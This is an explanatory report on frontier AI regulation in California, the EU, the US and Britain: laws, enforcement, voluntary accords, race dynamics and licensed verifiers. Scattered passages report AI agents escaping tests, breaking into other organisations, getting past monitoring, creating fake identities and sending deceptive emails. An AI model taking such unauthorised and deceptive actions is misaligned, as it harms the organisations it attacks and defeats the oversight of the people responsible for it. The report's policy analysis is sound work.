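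The clearest benefit of narrowing the bill was that California got a law at all, and two other states then copied it. SB 53 is also easier to apply because courts can compare what a company did with what it promised, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk for a technology with no settled testing methods. Developers can change their methods as models change without waiting for the legislature, and they already produce much of the required paperwork.

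SB 1047, which California gave up for a narrower law, would probably have covered the July attack, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company. The bill covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including cases in which a model acted on its own in a way that no user had requested. OpenAI could still have disputed how much the attack increased the risk. Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom had made a mistake in choosing the narrower law. But SB 1047 would not necessarily have prevented the attack. Its ban on unreasonable risk made an exception for training and reasonable evaluation, and the agents escaped during an evaluation. The bill's duty to protect systems and prepare for a shutdown before training would have been more relevant.

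### The first year of SB 53

Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way out of the dilemma between regulating too early and too late. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and publish evidence about them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better laws.

So far California has relied on companies' claims more than it has verified them. Ziosi and colleagues write that the state's approach empowers government bodies to verify these claims, while Americans for Responsible Innovation sees no systematic way to do so. SB 53 is closer to the second description, because it requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports it receives but doesn't provide for routine inspections or audits. Even Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen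 its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to test models and judge companies' safeguards.

The quality of the published frameworks is also uncertain, because a framework can cover all ten subjects and still miss the most important risk. When the legislature passed SB 53, it found that such frameworks were already industry practice among the major developers, but that not all of those developers gave consistent and sufficient information. The law requires publication but does not settle how much detail is enough, and Ziosi and colleagues still count this among the decisions California has to make. Constantin reports that OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules because of the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that its existing rules dealt poorly with the dangers of internal testing.

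California will also need people who can tell a good framework from a bad one, and it must compete for them with the companies it oversees. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one member of its writing group had moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another had moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. These moves are only anecdotal evidence, but they suggest that the pool of specialists is small.

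California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual report on critical safety incidents in 2027, and New York's first report is due in 2028. California's report will contain only anonymised totals, and the definition of an incident is so narrow that the total for 2026 could be zero, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that year that their models had escaped from tests. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the law directs it to review only which models and developers are covered, not what counts as an incident.

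## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the routine job of checking whether developers have kept their promises, a job that California's SB 53 gives to no official. Since August 2026 the office has been able to order developers to hand over documents, and the Commission can fine them if they refuse. According to the Commission, the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

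### Two layers of duties

The first layer of rules covers far more than frontier models. The AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video, according to *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Most American frontier laws start at a thousand times that much computing power.

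*Article 53*, as published online by the European Commission, lists what every developer of a general-purpose AI model must do. The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request. It must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

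The second layer applies to models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission's examples include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Systemic risk is therefore broader than catastrophic risk, which the American laws define by a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

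The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in the second layer, though the developer can argue that its model is less capable than that figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, based on criteria such as its test results or number of users. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so a start-up that trains a model above the threshold has the same duties as Google.

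artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the additional duties. A developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

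Article 55's duty to reduce risk goes further than California's SB 53. A developer breaks SB 53 by departing from its own safety plan, whereas the AI Office can also object that the plan was too weak. But Article 55 doesn't define an acceptable level of risk.

### What companies promise under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties of all developers, and a third chapter, on safety and security, covers systemic risk.

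A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a framework explaining how it will identify dangerous capabilities and what level of risk it will accept. It must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also promises to stop developing a model, or not to release it, if the risks are unacceptable by its criteria. The company chooses these criteria itself, as in California, but must justify them to the AI Office. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

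Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties. They must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which could be their own testing programme with an explanation of how it satisfies Article 55. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, says that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and warns other developers to expect more requests for information.

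The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. It must therefore show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

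The Code can't legally add duties to the Act. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a guide by the law firm Paul Weiss, quotes the Code's statement that it creates no new obligations. Meta still has reason to worry, because when a statute is vague and most competitors follow the same detailed code, officials are likely to measure every company against the code.

### One model from notification to fine

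A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will use more than 10²⁵ operations, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. A developer that plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations knows this in advance, so it may have to give notice before training begins.

If the developer has signed the Code, it must finish its framework within four weeks of the notification and send the AI Office a copy. It then tests the model during development. By the day of release, it normally sends the office a safety and security report describing the tests, the remaining risks and why it considers them acceptable. It doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

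Two months later, an agent running on the model breaks into a shipping company's computers. The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline is two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days if somebody dies, and 15 days for other serious harm to health or property. SB 53 probably wouldn't require the developer to report the break-in, because nobody was injured.

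If the report doesn't explain how the agent got past the developer's monitoring, the AI Office can demand more information under Article 91. If the answers are inadequate, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. Before August, the company had to agree to such access. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its newest model, while Anthropic had not.

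The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, and in serious cases restrict or withdraw the model. The developer may be able to end the case earlier by offering commitments, such as better monitoring of agents, which the Commission can make legally binding once it accepts them. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour.

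ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, ignored a request for information or answered it misleadingly, failed to carry out a required measure, or refused access to a model. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for ignored requests and refused access, but Article 101 applies the same maximum to all four violations.

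A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The €15 million alternative matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, but it could exceed a year's income for a start-up with little revenue.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

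The first cases arose before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the summer's attacks by 31 July, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set, sent to developers of advanced models, covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published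 a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. The recipients of the August requests included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models so that it doesn't have to rely entirely on the companies' results. On 9 October it convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping control. The panel's 60 independent experts include Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices.

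*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. It received the replies on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (KultureGeek).

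The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it says only that it is assessing the replies. It has not yet fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models.

A fine would face a legal obstacle, because the Act exempts some research done before a model's release and the attacks happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

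A fine could also take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, in December 2023 and fined it two years later. At that pace, a fine on OpenAI would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved would be long out of date. Draft procedural rules from October would allow an even longer case. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit for a fine, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

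Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to fix problems to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks companies have less to fear from fines than from an order to stop using a system until they can prove it complies.

The AI Office may struggle to handle many such cases at once. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has since announced 38 more posts. But the think tank Pour Demain, in a report that Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

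The AI Office also has few formal sources of outside information. Its complaints tool for the public doesn't cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. Insiders can report a developer anonymously, and companies that build products on a model can file a complaint about its developer. A company hacked by an AI agent can write to the office, but being a victim doesn't give it a formal right to complain under these rules.

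### High-risk uses and the Digital Omnibus

People who say that the EU has delayed the AI Act usually mean its rules for high-risk uses. These rules cover AI systems used for tasks such as hiring, grading exams and deciding who gets credit, whatever the size of the underlying model. The duties fall mainly on the companies that sell or use these systems, so a frontier developer has to comply only if it sells or uses one itself.

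The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed most high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

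The Commission said its 2025 consultations had revealed problems with putting the rules into practice, including delays to the technical standards that tell companies in detail how to comply. Without these standards, a small company selling recruitment software would have had to guess what counted as adequate testing and would have faced a fine if it guessed wrong.

Critics replied that the Commission was weakening people's rights to please industry. The campaign network European Digital Rights and more than 100 other organisations said in November 2025 that the wider omnibus package would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Job applicants must now wait another 16 months for these protections against biased hiring systems, although laws against discrimination still apply. Late standards are a good reason for some delay, but the new dates are fixed, so companies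 could face the same problem in 2027 if the standards are late again.

The Omnibus also made parts of the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The AI Office also became the sole supervisor of products that a developer builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. For these products, the office can inspect a company's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq's guide.

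### How strict the EU is with frontier developers

*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an AP story carried by KIRO 7, called the Act one of the most aggressive regulations the technology industry has faced. That describes the Commission's powers better than it describes what the Act requires of leading developers, who already did much of the required work.

| EU demand | What leading developers already did | What the EU rules change |
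|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published one, at first voluntarily and since January 2026 under SB 53 | Officials can object to its contents |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | Tested major models and published results in system cards | Officials can demand fuller results or test the model themselves |
| Incident reporting | Disclosed some incidents when they chose to | A legal duty to report, with deadlines for signatories |
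| Cybersecurity | Protected valuable weights for commercial reasons | Officials can demand evidence and require improvements |
| Training data | Said little about their sources | A public summary on an official template |

The Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it. The Code therefore probably doesn't require them to rebuild their safety programmes, although some may have signed to avoid closer scrutiny. The demands on copyright and training data met the most resistance. xAI rejected them, and the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies about them. A summary of training data could help authors and publishers sue, but it does little to prevent a catastrophe.

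The EU is stricter than California about who must comply, what they must report and how much they can be fined. But it doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, and it lets them propose their own limits on risk. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would be stricter in some ways, because it requires yearly audits by licensed verifiers, while the AI Office mostly has to request what it wants to see. The bill's fines could also exceed the EU's. At $1 million a day, a single violation lasting more than 600 days would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue more than 3% of that revenue.

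## Voluntary commitments and testing by agreement

The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's test results, but federal officials in the United States and ministers in Britain mostly have to ask for them. Government experts in those two countries test new models only with the developers' permission. Companies also write their own safety policies, and in September 2026 six of them made a joint promise to the American president.

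### A safety policy that depends on competitors

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two years before any American law required such a document. The policy set safeguards for each level of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks, and not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks within limits they had set. Legislators in California, New York and the EU later built on these documents.

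In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The policy now separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate AI research, for example, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone, but its own plan for such models includes keeping logs of all critical development work and publishing regular Risk Reports, with outside review.

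Anthropic says it eased its safety restrictions because the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI had taken a similar step in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

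Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are as good. Neither promise applies if a rival with weak safety measures is close behind, which is when a company would be most tempted to skimp on its own.

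According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders think that Anthropic broke its commitments, and some now consider any such promise by an AI company worthless. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in reply to some readers' questions that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but outsiders cannot tell from this when it will do so.

California's SB 53 makes large developers follow their published frameworks. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so if it broke a promise that appears only in the policy, the state might have no claim under that requirement.

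### Government testing without a statute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests frontier models for the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American frontier developer now takes part, though Meta isn't among the five companies.

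Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model could do if misused. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can be run on classified systems. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

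CAISI can't compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Congress hadn't given it permanent legal standing by May, so an administration could close it or change its purpose. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has already renamed it and renegotiated its agreements. One new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said CAISI also lacks the staff and computing power for rigorous testing (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

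Britain's AI Security Institute has more money but no more legal power. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute gives it a right to see a model. Government testing also carries risks. In July, the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and turned off key safeguards to measure how well they could hack. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, and it is now building stricter network controls.

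### Why Britain has no frontier bill

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and make the institute independent of ministers.

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration and partly because they worried that it would deter AI companies. By June 2025 they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which artists and AI companies were fighting over. A rule about dangerous models therefore had to wait for a settlement about training data. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier bill.

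The institute's success may also have made a law seem less urgent, because ministers can point out that the institute already gets to test leading models. But a company can withdraw its cooperation at any time, and it has the most reason to do so when it expects a bad result.

### The June 2026 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments and banks. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon apparently wouldn't qualify.

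Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government and the developer then choose the partners together. This early access is meant to let organisations such as hospitals and banks use the model to find and repair flaws in their software before criminals get a similar model.

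Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Congress remains free to create one.

The White House presented the resulting framework to leading AI companies on 4 August but decided not to publish it. Nolan's sources said it covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. It didn't clearly define what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. It appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. During the review, the company's own staff would reportedly have limited access to the model. If so, this voluntary framework restricts internal use more directly than any of the three state laws.

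Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework, which was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Adam Thierer, who usually argues for less regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Both criticisms could be right. The framework offers the public little protection because a company can legally refuse a review. But a company that wants government contracts may not feel free to refuse, and smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved".

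### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, while AP names its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but didn't sign.

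The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. Each company promises internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment and ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent committee of the board will oversee everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set a single testing method or appoint a common auditor, so the companies will also meet to agree on standards.

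Neither side can take the other to court for breaking the accord. The government can't use it to fine a company or stop a model, and a company can leave at any time. The companies can't hold the government to anything either, because the text allows the commitments to be turned into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that broke its promises could still face a deception claim from the FTC or a state.

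Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to check against. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January.

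### Why companies race

Anthropic justified dropping its pledge by describing what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. As an invented illustration, suppose two companies must each decide whether to hold back for safety or race ahead. Company A's result is listed first, and higher numbers are better for the company.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
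| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back.

A penalty of 2 for racing makes holding back the better choice for A. If B holds back, A gets 2 by racing, which is worse than 3. If B races, A gets 0 by racing, which is worse than 1. With these numbers, any penalty above 1 would be enough if the company expected to receive it. If a regulator caught only half of the companies that raced, the expected penalty would be 1, and companies would have no reason to prefer holding back.

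Companies that compete for years may not need a regulator to stop them from racing, because each can threaten to race later if the other races now. With these numbers, that threat works if a company values each round at least half as much as the one before. But it also requires that each company can see what the other is doing, and that neither believes winning one round would end the contest permanently.

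### The pauses of 2026

Several companies held back in 2026 even though no law or court had ordered them to and they faced no penalty for going ahead. The table therefore doesn't fully explain why companies hold back.

Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. It set no end date and said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported,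 citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Incidents seem to have been the main cause of the pauses. OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's followed the discovery that its models had broken into three organisations. The Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September pause to the escape of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

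An incident changes the payoffs in the table. A company whose agents have just attacked somebody can expect to lose customers if it happens again, and a court would be less likely to forgive a second accident. If the company expects these risks to reduce its payoff from racing by more than 1, it should hold back even if its rival doesn't. General law and reputation can therefore have some of the same effect as a regulator's penalty, at least while people remember the incident.

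It is hard to tell how much the threat of new laws contributed, because that threat grew at the same time. The EU's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and Congress had received the FRONTIER Act ten days earlier. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since few businesses want an agent that ignores its instructions.

The pauses with a known length lasted weeks, and some covered only part of a company's work. They are good evidence that a company will stop briefly to repair its safeguards, but weak evidence that it would wait a year while a rival caught up.

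Outsiders also had few ways to check the pauses. OpenAI decided which training to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to start again. Its public reports on losses of control were incomplete, which is a reason to be cautious about its account of the pauses. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, according to the news agency ANI. That could make later pauses easier to verify.

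### A pact between rivals

On 4 September, the legislators who wrote the three state frontier laws called on leading developers to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing framework, with third parties to verify that everyone kept to it. They were Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they didn't want the framework to replace legislation. They proposed it because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

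Verification would help a company that is willing to hold back as long as its rivals do, which is roughly Anthropic's position in its policy. But each company could still gain by being the first to break a pact to hold back, so the pact would need a penalty for violations. It would also need to include every developer close to the frontier, or those outside could keep advancing while the members held back.

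An agreement among AI companies to slow development could be illegal, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Companies could use a safety agreement to avoid the expense of competing. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The law firm adds that even the regular meetings on standards promised in the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns. Congress could exempt safety agreements, but it would have to decide who checks that companies are slowing down for safety rather than to protect their profits.

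## Independent audits and licensed verifiers

The White House accord promises outside auditors but doesn't settle what they must check. A compliance audit would cover only whether a developer followed its own safety plan, while an adequacy assessment would cover whether the plan is good enough. Suppose a plan requires staff to read the logs of the developer's AI agents once a month. A compliance auditor who found twelve monthly reviews would report that the company followed its plan. Someone assessing adequacy would object that monthly reviews are too infrequent, because OpenAI's agents needed only days to break into Hugging Face.

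### Two audits in one bill

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also need ongoing adequacy assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

The compliance auditor needs relevant experience but no licence. The developer must give the auditor access to records, staff and systems, but can require it to read documents on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, describes any serious departures from it and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

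A company with a weak plan could pass this audit easily. The bill limits the problem by having the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for every plan, but those rules would have to suit many different companies. An IVO would look at one company's models and judge whether its safeguards are enough.

### How an IVO would work

To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan covers the tests the IVO will use, how it will recommend corrections and check that the developer makes them, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves the details of independence to later rules, which must deal with conflicts of interest and sources of funding.

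The IVO reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't get the findings softened first. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any faults, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that is enough. If new evidence overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can consider an emergency order.

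Less urgent faults are harder to deal with, because an IVO can't order a developer to do anything. The bill penalises a developer that withholds records or doesn't answer a report, but sets no penalty for rejecting the recommendations. If a company said it intended to fix only one fault out of five, the IVO could call that inadequate, but the company could carry on unless the Under Secretary had written rules that made the corrections compulsory. The verdict would still embarrass the company, which must publish a redacted version. After an accident, a claimant could also try to use it as evidence of negligence.

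The IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives the IVO a good reason to report problems, but it might also protect itself by listing every conceivable fault, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct was the cause. Without some protection like this, few firms would accept work in which one mistake could lead to billions of dollars in claims, and a small firm couldn't pay those claims anyway. But the protection makes the threat of losing the licence very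 important, and that threat works only if the government finds out that an assessment was poor.

### Do the benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk?

An IVO must judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

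Suppose a model brings benefits of $20 billion a year and might cause a disaster costing $500 billion. If the IVO compares expected values, the model passes as long as the annual probability of disaster is below 4%, because 4% of $500 billion is $20 billion. Two IVOs that put the probability at 1% and 10% would therefore reach opposite decisions, and no existing test could show which estimate was right. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they can use trials in which thousands of patients have taken the drug.

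An IVO can measure narrower things, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network, how often testers get past its safeguards, and how quickly staff notice an escaped agent. It must then use its judgment to estimate the chance of a disaster from those results. Since each applicant proposes its own methods, the standard's meaning would depend on the methods approved, at least until the Under Secretary's minimum requirements narrowed the differences between them.

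Even with perfect information, the standard could be too lenient. If the probability of disaster in the example is 3%, the expected loss is $15 billion and the model passes. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would cut the probability to 1%, preventing $10 billion of expected loss. A company that refused to buy it would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula, but its existing safeguards would still be acceptable under the bill's definition, because the model's benefits exceed the risk even without the new safeguard.

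The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the benefits were only $2 billion a year, the model would fail the standard at any probability above 0.4%. This trade-off may be sensible when the people who benefit also bear the risk, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model.

### The case for competing verifiers

The idea of licensed private verifiers predates ChatGPT. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) was written by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which would probably have to hire an IVO if the bill passed. The paper describes two problems with the usual ways of regulating AI. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements quickly. Industry bodies can write technical standards, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should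 accept.

In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at banks that use AI. It licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve this outcome, and each bank must buy services from one of them. The original proposal, Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), specifies that the private regulators don't compete on how well they achieve public goals. All must meet the government's target, so they would have to compete on other things, such as price and convenience.

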